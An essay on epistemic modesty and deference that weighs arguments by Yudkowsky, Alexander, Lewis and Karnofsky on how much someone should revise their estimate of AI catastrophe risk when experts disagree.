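# Epistemic modesty and deference in judging AI risk: the effective altruist arguments

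## Trusting your own judgement: Yudkowsky's case against modesty and Scott Alexander's reply

Epistemic modesty means taking account of who believes what, and how reliable those people are, when forming one's own beliefs. How epistemically modest a person should be is an old question in philosophy. It has become a practical one in effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to help others. Many of them think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. People who have studied the possibility disagree widely about how likely it is, and members must choose careers and donations long before anyone settles the question.

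Suppose a reader works through one argument that AI will probably escape human control. She finds no flaw in it and concludes that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Then she learns that informed people put the probability anywhere from under 1% to over 90%. Should she change her own estimate, and by how much?

The way arguments are found and spread can be a reason to revise an estimate of AI risk, whatever the arguments say. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, attributes an unease about very high estimates (such as 80% by 2070) partly to selection in which arguments people discover and pass on. If far more effort goes into finding reasons why AI will kill everyone than into finding reasons why it won't, a newcomer will meet a persuasive case for doom whether or not doom is likely. Sempere still thinks the risk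 is important, and objects only to treating it as almost certain.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 50% in rain. A person's p(doom) is their credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. Definitions vary, and a p(doom) of 10% by 2070 is a different claim from a p(doom) of 10% with no time limit.

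The reader reached her estimate by taking the inside view, weighing the arguments and evidence on the question itself. To take the outside view is to judge by how often similar people have been right or how similar cases have turned out. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the days each job should take, and the outside view when they ask how late their neighbours' kitchens were.

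Her own impression is the credence she would hold from the arguments alone, say 60%. Her all-things-considered credence also takes other people's opinions into account. If the spread of estimates brings it down to 25%, she should act on 25%, even though her own impression is still 60%. Deference is moving one's credence towards someone else's because they hold it, not because of their reasons. She defers if she drops to 40% on hearing only that a researcher's figure is 10%, but not if she drops to 40% because the researcher shows her a flaw in the argument. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as oneself to be right on the question. Two radiologists with the same training and record are peers about a scan, but may not be peers about AI.

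### When an outsider can know better

The best-known case for trusting your own judgement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that works on AI alignment (roughly, designing AI systems whose goals stay safe as they grow more capable). *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017), criticises the argument that you can't expect to succeed where others have failed, because you may be deluding yourself about being better than they are. The programmer Hal Finney held an extreme version of this view, that the average opinion of humanity is a better guide than one's own on most issues.

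Yudkowsky thinks deference is sometimes right, and he defers completely to the market on the relative prices of heavily traded shares over the next few months. Firms pay physics PhDs millions to get those prices right, feedback comes fast, and anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. No central authority can veto the correction. A $20 note that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake, because someone would have picked up a real one, and an amateur's hot stock tip is probably wrong for the same reason. He objects when people extend this reasoning to institutions that have none of these features.

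The book sorts the causes of institutional failure into three groups, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains with examples in *Book Review: Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In some cases the people who decide gain nothing from being right. Yudkowsky believed that Japan's central bank was creating too little money. In Alexander's invented scoring, the bankers gain 10 points for a boom under either policy, lose 10 for a slump under loose money, and lose nothing for a slump under tight money, because they did the respectable thing. A banker who gives tight money a 20% chance of producing a boom would then benefit from loosening only if it raised that chance above 60%. Everyone at the bank could therefore know that loose money was the better bet for Japan and still not choose it.

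In other cases somebody has the knowledge, but it cannot reach the people who need it. Honest experts cannot easily make themselves heard, since cranks sound just as urgent. According to the book, American hospitals were still giving some infants intravenous nutrition with the wrong mix of fats years after specialists knew of a better one, and this killed many of them. Alexander guesses that perhaps 10,000 parents were affected. If a tenth of them search for answers and a tenth of those can tell this true alarm from the false ones, a hundred people are left to petition the regulator.

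A system may also have faults in several places, so that no single actor can repair it. For example, researchers might want citations and funders might want prestige, while a project that would save many lives would bring neither. A single altruist in either group would then find no partner in the other.

None of this requires the outsider to be smarter than the insiders. Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, sums up the resulting test: contrarians usually fail where many others are competing for the same prize, and can succeed where bad incentives keep an institution from acting on what its own experts may already know. A random blogger won't be right that IBM's shares are mispriced, but might be right that a central bank has blundered.

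Yudkowsky applies the test to his own field. He recalls that almost nobody in academia worked on AI alignment before 2015. If academics choose topics that earn citations, their absence is weak evidence about whether there was useful work to do.

### How well the examples hold up

The book relies heavily on two anecdotes. In one, Yudkowsky had read economics bloggers, above all Scott Sumner, and judged that they knew better than the Bank of Japan what its monetary policy should be. He had not worked out a policy himself, and a friend asked how he could claim to know this. Within a month the bank, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply, and Yudkowsky reports that real growth then reached 2.3% after a downward trend.

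That last part seems to be wrong. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), Matthew Barnett checked the official figures and found that, apart from the global recession, Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2% that year, with no clear change of trend afterwards, and the Bank of Japan kept missing its 2% inflation target until 2022. Barnett does not conclude that printing money was a mistake, and Yudkowsky may well have backed the right economist. But Yudkowsky offered the episode as a rare case in which events had tested an outsider's judgement, and he misread the result. People who use their own track record to decide when to trust themselves need to be able to assess it accurately.

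Yudkowsky's other anecdote is about his wife's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The usual treatment, an hour a day in front of a light box, had not helped, but sunlight in Chile had. So he hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600, without first agonising over why no doctor had suggested it. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

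*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen et al., 2022) later reported a randomised trial of much the same idea. For four weeks, 62 patients used either a very brightly lit room at home for at least six hours a day or a standard light box for half an hour a day. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. An exploratory analysis linked more light to more improvement within the bright-room group. This is a respectable result for an amateur's idea, but it falls well short of showing that medicine had overlooked a cure. The trial also leaves open whether bright rooms help people whom light boxes have failed.

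The lamps worked as a bet because the stake was small and the answer came within a winter. In a long comment beneath *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* (2017), Yudkowsky's closing chapter, a reader points out that when those conditions do not hold, you also need to know what proportion of good-looking ideas are good. The theory of institutional failure covers only how likely society is to overlook a good idea. Without that proportion, you cannot use the theory to work out how likely an overlooked idea is to be good.

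Suppose 1,000 ideas look good to the people who hold them, but only 10 are good. If society is so inept that it has overlooked all 10, along with 890 of the bad ones, an overlooked idea still has only a 1 in 90 chance of being good. Bad incentives can likewise explain why the world would ignore a correct argument about AI risk, but a reader can't infer from them what share of equally convincing warnings are correct.

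The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017). He argues that broken institutions show that people can often do better by acting for themselves, for example by buying index funds instead of an adviser's stock picks, but not that an amateur can tell which side is right when experts disagree. For that, the amateur has to be better than those experts, and not just better than the general public, at judging who is reasoning well. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing probability theory and practising against one's biases gives some such advantage. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that these habits pick out the better judges in practice, or that the advantage is large enough to justify the disagreements he has in mind. Hanson's objection seems to me the more damaging one for AI risk, where the reader has to choose between disagreeing experts rather than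 between herself and a committee of bankers.

 She has to choose among experts who contradict one another.

### Alexander's defence of the outside view

Yudkowsky also attacks modesty as a doctrine. In passages that Alexander quotes, he complains that it is not part of normal probability theory and that he has not seen its advocates outperform anyone. He would pay attention if they had a sound formal theory and went on to achieve great things by being modest. Until then, he advises spending most of one's thought on the question itself, less on an even-handed judgement of how reliable the authorities and oneself are, and very little on anything more abstract. He allows for deference to particular people who have earned it, and after losing some arguments he learned to hesitate before disagreeing with two colleagues.

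Alexander admires the book's account of institutions but calls its treatment of the outside view "the biggest disappointment of this book". He gives the example of his father, who used to attend sales presentations for time-shares (part-ownership of a holiday home) and come out convinced each time that he should buy one. The family would remind him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it. Eventually he accepted that he was one of the people impressed by time-share presentations, and that almost all of them are wrong. He still found the presentation just as convincing, but he didn't buy.

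A stranger example comes from *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, a book about three psychiatric patients who each believed he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded, but none went on to doubt himself. At most one of them could be right, so at least two were wrong, and none had better evidence than the others.

Alexander's memory of reading books on Atlantis and ancient astronauts as a child comes closest to the reader's position. He could not refute them, and nobody else had bothered to refute most of them. But the ones that someone had rebutted well had been just as convincing as the rest, so he no longer saw much reason to believe an argument just because it was convincing and he knew of no answer to it.

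Alexander uses these cases to answer the demand for a record of great deeds. Modesty exists to prevent serious mistakes, and mistakes that people avoid leave no record: "Every time my father doesn't buy a time-share, modesty has triumphed." Looking for its benefits among the very successful is like asking which billionaires got rich by not buying shares. Alexander does not address the complaint about formal theory. His reply also fits some decisions better than others. Refusing a time-share is safe, but someone who talks herself out of a correct warning about AI has made a serious mistake too.

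Yudkowsky answers the worry about bad judges trusting themselves by saying that he expects his readers to be more rational than average. He jokes that he will withdraw the claim if more than 30% of the world's population reads the book. In the closing chapter he adds that the book should help underconfident people more than overconfident ones, and that he had considered plots to get printed copies only to the underconfident. Alexander thinks the assumption about readers is probably true, but he compares the book to a financial guide that tells all its readers they are brilliant investors and should buy lots of shares, in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett. That advice may be excellent for Buffett, but it doesn't help other readers find out whether they invest as well as he does.

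### Judging one's own judgement

Alexander concedes that people can push the outside view into absurdity. About half of Americans, he says, believe in creation and half in evolution, so half of those with a view are wrong, and a believer in evolution should apparently lower her confidence to 50%. She can object that her side has the best biologists, but a creationist can object that his has the best preachers and the deepest knowledge of Genesis. Both are then among the people who think their own side is better qualified to judge, and half of those people are wrong too. Alexander thinks the correct response is sometimes to rudely refuse to go along with the argument.

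But the patients in Ypsilanti could refuse too. Alexander imagines one of them explaining that the archangel Gabriel has spoken to him, while his rival merely saw a dove, and anyone can hallucinate a dove. He has met people who make the same argument about partisan media. They agree that it distorts everyone's politics, but exempt themselves because their own news source uses real statistics. The claim to have better grounds feels the same to the patient as it does to the biologist's defender, though only the defender is right.

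A reader who takes the outside view on AI risk will get very different estimates depending on which group she places herself in. She is one of the people whom an argument has convinced that the world may soon end, and every earlier member of that group has been wrong. She is also one of the people who have studied a technical question and agree with some of the leading researchers on it, and that group has been right much more often. To choose between the groups, she has to use her own judgement about AI, which she had hoped to avoid.

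Someone deciding whether to trust her own opinion over other people's has to judge whether certain conditions hold, then whether to trust that judgement, and so on without end. Yudkowsky stops the regress by taking his reasoning about his own reliability more or less at face value, unless he has strong evidence that a particular person reasons better. Alexander objects that this works only for people whose reasoning about their reliability is already good. He compares his discomfort to the puzzle about being a brain in a vat. He does not believe that he is one, but it annoys him that a real brain in a vat would think the same thing for the same reason. Hanson also leaves the problem open, asking how anyone could tell that they were overlooking the signs of their own unreliability.

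Yudkowsky recommends betting on every question that will be resolved and learning from the losses. This is good advice for questions about monetary policy or winter depression. But a person who bets on human extinction can never collect, so the reader would have to train on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Alexander's review is about judgement in general, and it gives no figure for AI risk and no rule for how far her 60% should move. Gregory Lewis tried to supply such a rule in the same year.

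## Gregory Lewis's case for strong modesty

Almost everyone accepts some epistemic modesty. If you leave for work on Tuesday and find that all your neighbours have put their bins out, you should at least doubt your belief that collection is on Thursday. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) starts with easy cases like this and then defends a much stronger view. He argues that in virtually all cases, the credences of your epistemic peers and superiors (people more likely than you to be right on the question) should dominate your own, and that your own opinion should count for no more than any single peer's.

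Strong modesty could greatly change a reader's estimate of AI risk. Suppose her own impression is 60%, and she has twenty peers whose impressions average 10%. Her impression gets the same weight as each of theirs, so her estimate should be about 12%, however convincing she still finds her own argument.

### Why peers should meet in the middle

Lewis's first argument concerns two people looking at a tree. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. They are peers about trees, and each has heard all of the other's reasons. An outsider, Oliver, knows only their credences and that they are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so his credence should be 0.6.

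We can check this by scoring each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 means the tree is an oak and 0 means it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, which averages 0.20, while Oliver scores 0.16. If it isn't, Adam scores 0.64 and Beatrice 0.16, which averages 0.40, while Oliver scores 0.36. Oliver beats their average by 0.04 either way. One of them will always beat him on a particular tree, but nobody knows in advance which one.

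Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows. Adam has no more reason to think that Beatrice is missing something than to think that he is, so Lewis concludes that both should move to 0.6 as well.

This position is close to what philosophers call the equal weight view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks into three claims. The first is that a peer's disagreement is a reason to think you are mistaken. The second is that this reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you to think you are right. The third is that you may discount the peer's opinion only on grounds independent of the disagreement, which means you can't decide that someone isn't your peer just because she disagrees with you. Similarly, if your thermometer reads 72 and an equally reliable one reads 75, you can't dismiss the other reading just because it isn't from your thermometer.

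Some philosophers resist modesty by appealing to evidence that people cannot share. Peter van Inwagen suggests that you may have an insight you can't communicate, in which case your peer lacks some of your evidence. Richard Feldman imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window. One seems to see the dean in the quad, while the other sees nobody. Neither can share the experience, but both should become much less sure, because each has private evidence and neither has a reason to think their own is better.

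Lewis argues that after averaging, Adam should not move back towards his own estimate because of what he knows about leaves. His 0.8 already reflects that knowledge, so he would be counting it twice. If he moved from 0.6 back up to 0.7, he would be giving his own judgement three times the weight of Beatrice's, though he has agreed that it is no better than hers.

Thomas Kelly has used the worry about double-counting to argue for the opposite conclusion. If Beatrice's credence merely stands in for her evidence, and Adam has already weighed that evidence, he would count it twice by counting her credence too. Lewis has the stronger argument as long as Adam might have weighed the evidence badly, because Beatrice's credence of 0.4 is evidence about how well Adam reads leaves, even though it adds nothing to what he knows about the leaves themselves.

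The case for averaging seems stronger with more judges. If many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average usually beats nearly all the individual guesses. In Lewis's simple model, the guesses scatter around the true number, and the typical error of the average is that of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging ten guesses cuts the typical error by a factor of about three, and averaging a hundred cuts it by a factor of ten.

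Lewis argues that better judges deserve more weight. He compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing, so he concludes that a layperson should adopt the expert's answer.

### "How are you better?"

Lewis offers a practical rule of thumb. A person should identify the expert class, meaning the group best placed to answer the question, and believe the answer its members converge on. If they don't converge, the person should have little confidence in any answer. Under this rule, the person's own impression of the arguments should make no difference.

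Strong modesty still applies to you after a few months of careful reading. Suppose you study macroeconomics and side with the neo-Keynesians. An outsider who knew that professional economists were divided would barely change her mind on learning that one more amateur had joined one side. You should not change yours much either when you are that amateur.

Lewis is especially wary of single arguments that seem to settle a question. An introductory economics course appears to prove that a minimum wage hurts the workers it is meant to help, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than that wage. But Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists who were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would cost low-skilled workers jobs, and who leaned in favour of the policy overall. All of them had taken the introductory course. Similarly, if researchers who are relaxed about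 AI risk already know the argument that convinced a reader to worry, that argument is weaker evidence than it seemed to her.

Yudkowsky would look for incentives that make the experts unreliable. Lewis asks in reply, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly does not help you unless you forecast better, and political bias among economists is no reason to trust an amateur who may share it. Even if only the experts have a particular fault, they may still be more reliable than you overall because they know so much more. If you do discredit professional philosophers on consciousness, for example, there will still be intelligent people outside universities who have thought hard about it. If they don't share your confidence, you have the same problem with a new group of experts.

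Lewis also doubts that institutions often go so wrong that their output is unrelated to the truth. For example, a drug company wants evidence that its product works whether or not it does, but that evidence is easier to get when the drug works. He thinks people with a reputation for being correct contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. When one of them attacks a consensus, he thinks you should become less confident in it without switching sides. His case against Yudkowsky relies heavily on this judgment of contrarians, which he bases on his own observations rather than a count of their predictions.

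Somebody with a new argument can still be ahead of the experts. Lewis advises such a person to predict what the experts would think after hearing the argument, then publish it and see. He passes on a suggestion to turn this into a bet, where the contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument. If the expert moves substantially towards the contrarian's view, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the contrarian pays.

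### Where averaging goes wrong

Lewis concedes in a footnote that simple averaging does not quite work as a rule for peers, but he expects a more precise account to give effectively the same results. However, an example he takes from Hal Finney, the programmer who held the extreme version of modesty, shows that the results can be very different.

Somebody flips two coins, and both land heads. You see only the first coin and I see only the second. Each of us reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads, so averaging our estimates would still give 1/2. But either of us would have reported zero after seeing tails. Once we hear each other's estimates, we should both conclude that the probability is 1.

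Finney's coins are compatible with Lewis's point about symmetry, since we still end up with the same credence. Symmetry implies that peers with the same information should agree, but not that they should agree on the midpoint. Splitting the difference makes sense for Adam and Beatrice because they have shared all their reasons and differ only in how they weigh them. Lewis recommends it even when they have not talked, but it can fail in that case. When peers have seen different evidence, each one's credence is a clue to evidence the other lacks, so the right credence may lie outside the range of their opinions.

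This could matter for AI risk. Suppose two researchers both started at 5%, and independent evidence has brought each of them to 20%. Averaging their estimates gives 20%, but combining their evidence by the ordinary rules of probability gives about 54%.

Separate evidence is hard to find, though. *Review We can't disagree forever* describes two people, each 90% confident that a coin favours heads, who should both move to about 94% on learning that they agree. This figure follows if the coin lands on its favoured side nine times in ten, each person has seen one toss land heads, and there is an even chance they saw the same toss. Two separate tosses would justify about 99%, and one shared toss only 90%. People who formed their views on AI from the same few essays have nearly the same evidence, like two people who saw the same toss, so their agreement should add little to their confidence.

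Shared sources also weaken the argument from large numbers, because dividing by the square root assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Let s be the typical error of one judge, n the number of judges, and r the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of their average (the square of its typical error) is then

(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0, this reduces to s²/n, which is Lewis's case. If r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake and a thousand judges are no better than one. Suppose there are a hundred judges with s = 1 and r = 0.3. The variance is 0.307, so the typical error is about 0.55, where Lewis's formula gives 0.1. The hundred judges together are about as accurate as three independent judges. Adding thousands more would hardly help, because the typical error can't fall below the square root of 0.3, which is also about 0.55.

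This gives the reader reason to trust the average less than the number of people behind it would suggest, but not to go back to 60%. An error of 0.55 is still much smaller than her own error of 1, and if she has read the same essays as everyone else, she probably shares their mistakes. Lewis recognizes the problem when he discounts popular belief in God because believers did not reach it independently. But his figures for ten and a hundred guessers don't apply to any group whose members learned from each other.

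### Reporting one credence and acting on another

Modesty can make opinions less independent. In Lewis's example, Adam's impression is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice averages the two and announces 0.6, while Adam keeps announcing 0.8. Charlie, whose impression is 0.4, then averages it with their announced figures and gets 0.6. The three original impressions average only 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion twice, once directly and once through Beatrice.

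The distortion gets worse as more people join. Suppose seven more people arrive one at a time, each with their own impression of 0.4, and each averages it with all the figures announced so far. Each will announce 0.6. The average impression of the ten is now 0.44, but a newcomer sees nine people at 0.6 and one at 0.8. The group has settled on a number that none of its members would have reached alone, even though nobody reasoned carelessly or lied.

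Lewis's remedy is to keep a person's own impressions separate from their all-things-considered credences. Beatrice should report her own impression, 0.4, but act on her all-things-considered credence, 0.6. He thinks impressions are usually more useful to share, because others can combine them with their own without counting anyone's view twice.

Others had drawn the same distinction earlier. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to a 2008 blog discussion in which Finney asked what to call a person's own impression and Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression". A year later Robin Hanson pointed out that impressions and beliefs can be hard to tell apart. If you looked up a fact in an encyclopedia yesterday, and someone else dimly remembers looking it up long ago, it is unclear which of you has an impression and which has a belief. Few people have personally checked every step of an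 argument about AI, so most people's own impressions of the risk already contain some deference. Behaviour also conveys information, so if a donor reports 60% but gives money as if the risk were 12%, onlookers will be unsure which number to count.

Lewis also uses the two credences to answer the worry that if everyone deferred, nobody would examine the arguments and experts' mistakes would never be corrected. He replies that you can work hard on an unpopular theory while accepting that it is probably wrong, because a community in which many people do this will sometimes find something. His example is Scott Sumner, the economist whose criticism of the Bank of Japan had persuaded Yudkowsky to depart from the consensus. Sumner argues for his own theories, but says that an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy, since he can see "no objective reason to favor my view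 over Krugman's".

Few people may be able to live by strong modesty. Lewis admits that those who make great discoveries might need to be overconfident, and that few people could spend a career on an idea they expect to fail. He suggests a division of labour in which eccentrics look for new ideas and more sober people weigh them.

### Must a modest person give up modesty?

Epistemologists are the obvious experts on how to respond to disagreement, and Lewis concedes that only a minority of them hold views like his. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, the view that one should give ground to peers has received "largely negative attention" since philosophers introduced it. A strongly modest person therefore seems obliged to defer to the critics and abandon strong modesty. The philosopher Brian Weatherson raises the same puzzle for the equal weight view, which some of his equally well-informed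 friends accept and others reject.

Lewis has several replies, which he calls incomplete. He suspects that many critics are defending a right to stand firm rather than claiming that people who stand firm are more accurate. He also points out that other respectable theories, such as those about how to divide one's credence among rival moral views, get into trouble when applied to themselves. In the end he recommends being modest about everything except modesty.

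Elga (2010) defends such an exception in *How to disagree about how to disagree*. The paper argues that a view is self-refuting if it requires us to move towards the other side's position in every disagreement, but that it can avoid this by exempting disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, replies that the exemption is arbitrary and that existing defences of it fail.

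The exception is awkward for Lewis because he asks anyone who rejects expert opinion why their own judgment is better, and he has no convincing answer when the experts are epistemologists. But the objection is about whether a modest person can consistently believe in modesty. It doesn't settle whether averaging makes people more accurate, and the arithmetic in the oak tree example doesn't depend on what epistemologists think.

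A regress causes more practical trouble. *Epistemic modesty*, a blog post published a few days after Lewis's essay, starts from much the same symmetry argument. Suppose you become less confident in all your beliefs because your way of reasoning might be flawed. Your corrected way of reasoning might be flawed too, so you should become less confident again, and so on until you believe hardly anything. The post considers ways to stop this, such as showing that the corrections soon become negligible, but finds none that clearly works. Lewis's rule of thumb avoids the regress only because people who use it stop after one round.

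### Choosing the experts

You have to decide whom to defer to before you can defer. Lewis borrows Eric Drexler's example of someone in the early 1940s wondering whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones are on the way. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To pick the physicists, you need to see that the question is about physics, which already requires some understanding of the answer.

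Lewis accepts that this begins to look like taking the inside view. He suggests checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or whether a third party with access to both took a side, as the American and German governments did by backing the physicists. Their support would not have helped an ordinary person at the time, since both governments kept the work secret.

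A more promising suggestion is to use your own judgement to work out which questions matter, and then defer to the experts on each one. For example, astronomers who dismissed space travel agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but they were not experts on whether anyone could build such a rocket. On that question, one should have deferred to the rocket scientists.

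Applying strong modesty takes considerable judgement, as five of Lewis's own credences show. He published them because Carl Shulman, who had discussed the essay with him, suspected that strong modesty would lead to absurd answers. Lewis puts the existence of God at about 10%. Most people believe in God, but he largely discounts them because their beliefs are not independent. He also discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom believe, because believers are more likely to enter the field. He relies mainly on well-informed and intelligent people in general, who tend to be atheists, though some impressive religious thinkers keep him from going much lower. Each step is reasonable, but someone who made slightly different adjustments could report a very different number and call it equally modest. Lewis acknowledges in a footnote that such choices leave room to fudge the result.

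### What the rule implies for AI risk

AI risk is not among the five cases, and the essay gives no estimate for it. Lewis does criticize the communities where many such estimates circulate, effective altruism and the overlapping "rationalist" community that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing. He says their members arrogantly dismiss outside experts on subjects they barely know, while deferring to a few of their own "thought leaders" almost to the point of "fawning obeisance". This is one insider's impression, since he names no one and gives no data. If he is right, a thousand effective altruists who agree about AI may represent only a few independent judgments.

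The question may also have few real experts. Lewis faced this problem in his own job studying biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe, which hardly anyone had investigated. He recommends imagining that many people at least as reasonable as you had looked into the question, and asking whether you would expect them to agree with you. If not, he thinks you should be less confident than your own analysis suggests.

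Under Lewis's rule, the reader should have little confidence in any answer when the experts are split, as they are on AI. She should give up her confident view that catastrophe is more likely than not, but she shouldn't become confident that the risk is negligible, since the experts haven't converged on that either. Lewis adds in a footnote that before a large, irreversible decision such as a career change, it may be wise to wait for a while after the balance of opinion has tipped. While she waits, she can't use the rule to decide whether to act as though the risk were 5% or 40%.

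## Partial deference: Karnofsky's cluster thinking and Shlegeris's marked assumptions

A reader who can't tell whether the risk is 5% or 40% still has to decide what to do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a way to make such choices in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). Under his method, expert opinion can determine what a person does even if it doesn't change her view of the arguments.

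Sequence thinking means making a decision with a single model. You break the decision into questions, answer each with your best guess, and accept the conclusion that follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several angles and weighing the conclusions you reach from each, with a limit on how much weight an uncertain angle can get.

### Two charities

Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds of colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. She halves the vaccination estimate because the evidence may be overstated, and halves it again because the organisation may be incompetent. She cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% because she has doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer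 the vaccination charity, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better track record.

After these cuts, the vaccination charity's estimate is a quarter of its original value, and the space charity's is 1/8,000 of its original value. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, which it easily could be if the donor counts all the people who might one day live on other planets. The donor would then make the same choice as before taking expert opinion into account.

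A cluster thinker starts from the same facts. The calculation favours the space charity, but she gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. Expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation all favour vaccination, and she is fairly confident in each. To use invented numbers, if the calculation can contribute at most 1 point and the other three contribute 2 each, vaccination wins by 6 points to 1. The score stays the same even if she learns that space is a million times more valuable than she thought.

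Karnofsky sets the limit by robustness, roughly how likely a conclusion is to survive more information and better thinking. A sequence thinker would normally put a 50% chance that a coin lands heads and a 50% chance that a charity fails for an unforeseen reason into a calculation in the same way, but only the first is robust. Karnofsky also requires arguments with stranger practical implications to be more robust. When a calculation is robust enough, as in some engineering, cluster and sequence thinking give the same answer.

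### What one bad step can do

Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson lists ten conditions that must all hold and gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If each has a probability of 65%, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%, which might make cryonics worth paying for. But if the correct probability for one of them is 0.00001, the chance falls to about 2 in 10 million. Overlooking a condition that is very unlikely to hold would also make the estimate far too high.

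Karnofsky infers that such mistakes usually make unconventional plans look better than they are, since a plan needs many things to go right. This doesn't fully apply to AI risk, because an estimate can be too low if it leaves out a way catastrophe could happen, as well as too high if it leaves out something catastrophe requires. If a reader puts the chance of AI systems seizing control at 10% and then notices a separate 5% chance that someone uses AI to engineer a devastating pandemic, her total rises to about 14.5%.

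If she gives every step a moderate probability, her p(doom) also depends on which outcome she breaks into steps. Four conditions at 65% each multiply to about 18%, so her p(doom) is about 18% if they are conditions for catastrophe and about 82% if they are conditions for avoiding it.

### Why limit an argument instead of discounting it?

Suppose a drunk man works out that he has excellent reasons to jump from a height. He could discount the argument because he is drunk, but he would still be drunk when deciding how much to discount it. In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky suggests the man would do better with a rule that stops any uncertain argument from overriding normal behaviour, however large the supposed benefit. This also offers a way out of the regress that troubled Alexander, since the man doesn't need an accurate estimate of his own reliability. Somebody still has to choose the limit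 on an argument's influence, ideally when their judgment isn't impaired.

Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one extreme model dominate. If one model's output differs from the others' by a factor of ten billion, the likely cause is a coding error.

Several people objected in the comments. Robert Wiblin imagined a donor who believes the solar system is all that exists and gives a space charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact, but prefers a rival charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than the donor thought. The score is already at its maximum, so the donor's choice doesn't change. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails in the cases where the most is at stake. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might react to the discovery in the same way,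 and he denied that his method trades good average results for good results in the typical case.

Nick Beckstead wanted a method that would let one vague but plausible path to a nuclear meltdown outweigh several confident points about what is rude or against company policy. He also found trouble in a formula that Karnofsky had published alongside the post, which weights each model's estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose one model values a bet at 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and another values it at 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives

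(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089.

The second model gets a hundredth of the first one's weight, even though an uncertainty of 100 is tiny compared with the gap between their estimates. Beckstead's first instinct was to weight each model by how likely it is to be right. If the two were equally likely, the combined estimate would be 5,500.

These objections matter for AI, where the argument for catastrophe is uncertain and the stakes are very high. A limit low enough to protect a donor from every speculative scheme would also stop her from acting on a correct warning. Karnofsky's answer to Wiblin works only if the limit is set roughly right, and he offers no procedure for setting it.

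Cluster thinking can also hide rationalisation. Beckstead worried that a person with ten arguments for a view can lose one without reconsidering the view, because nine remain. When Helen Toner asked how to distinguish this from soundly weighing many considerations, Karnofsky said he often mistakes each for the other.

### Choosing without a p(doom)

Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguishes from correct beliefs. His cluster thinker picks the vaccination charity without deciding how likely space colonisation is. In the same way, a reader might take a one-year research job because it suits her, teaches her skills she could use elsewhere, and would be valuable if her worry about AI is right. These reasons don't help her work out whether the risk is 12% or 60%.

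Cluster thinking limits the influence of a speculative argument whatever its conclusion, so a speculative argument that AI is safe should get little weight too. It does not turn uncertain probabilities into low ones. Someone who combines her own 60% estimate of AI catastrophe with the failure of past doomsday predictions and arrives at 20% is averaging credences, which needs a separate defence.

Karnofsky criticises sequence thinking but believes the world needs more of it. It exposes assumptions so that others can challenge them, and it can lead to unpopular ideas that later prove important. He prefers sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final decision. He also admits he was too slow to accept several conclusions that he first took for naive chains of logic, including effective altruists' views about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying.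 Others had investigated those chains much more thoroughly than he had realised.

### When the experts have not looked

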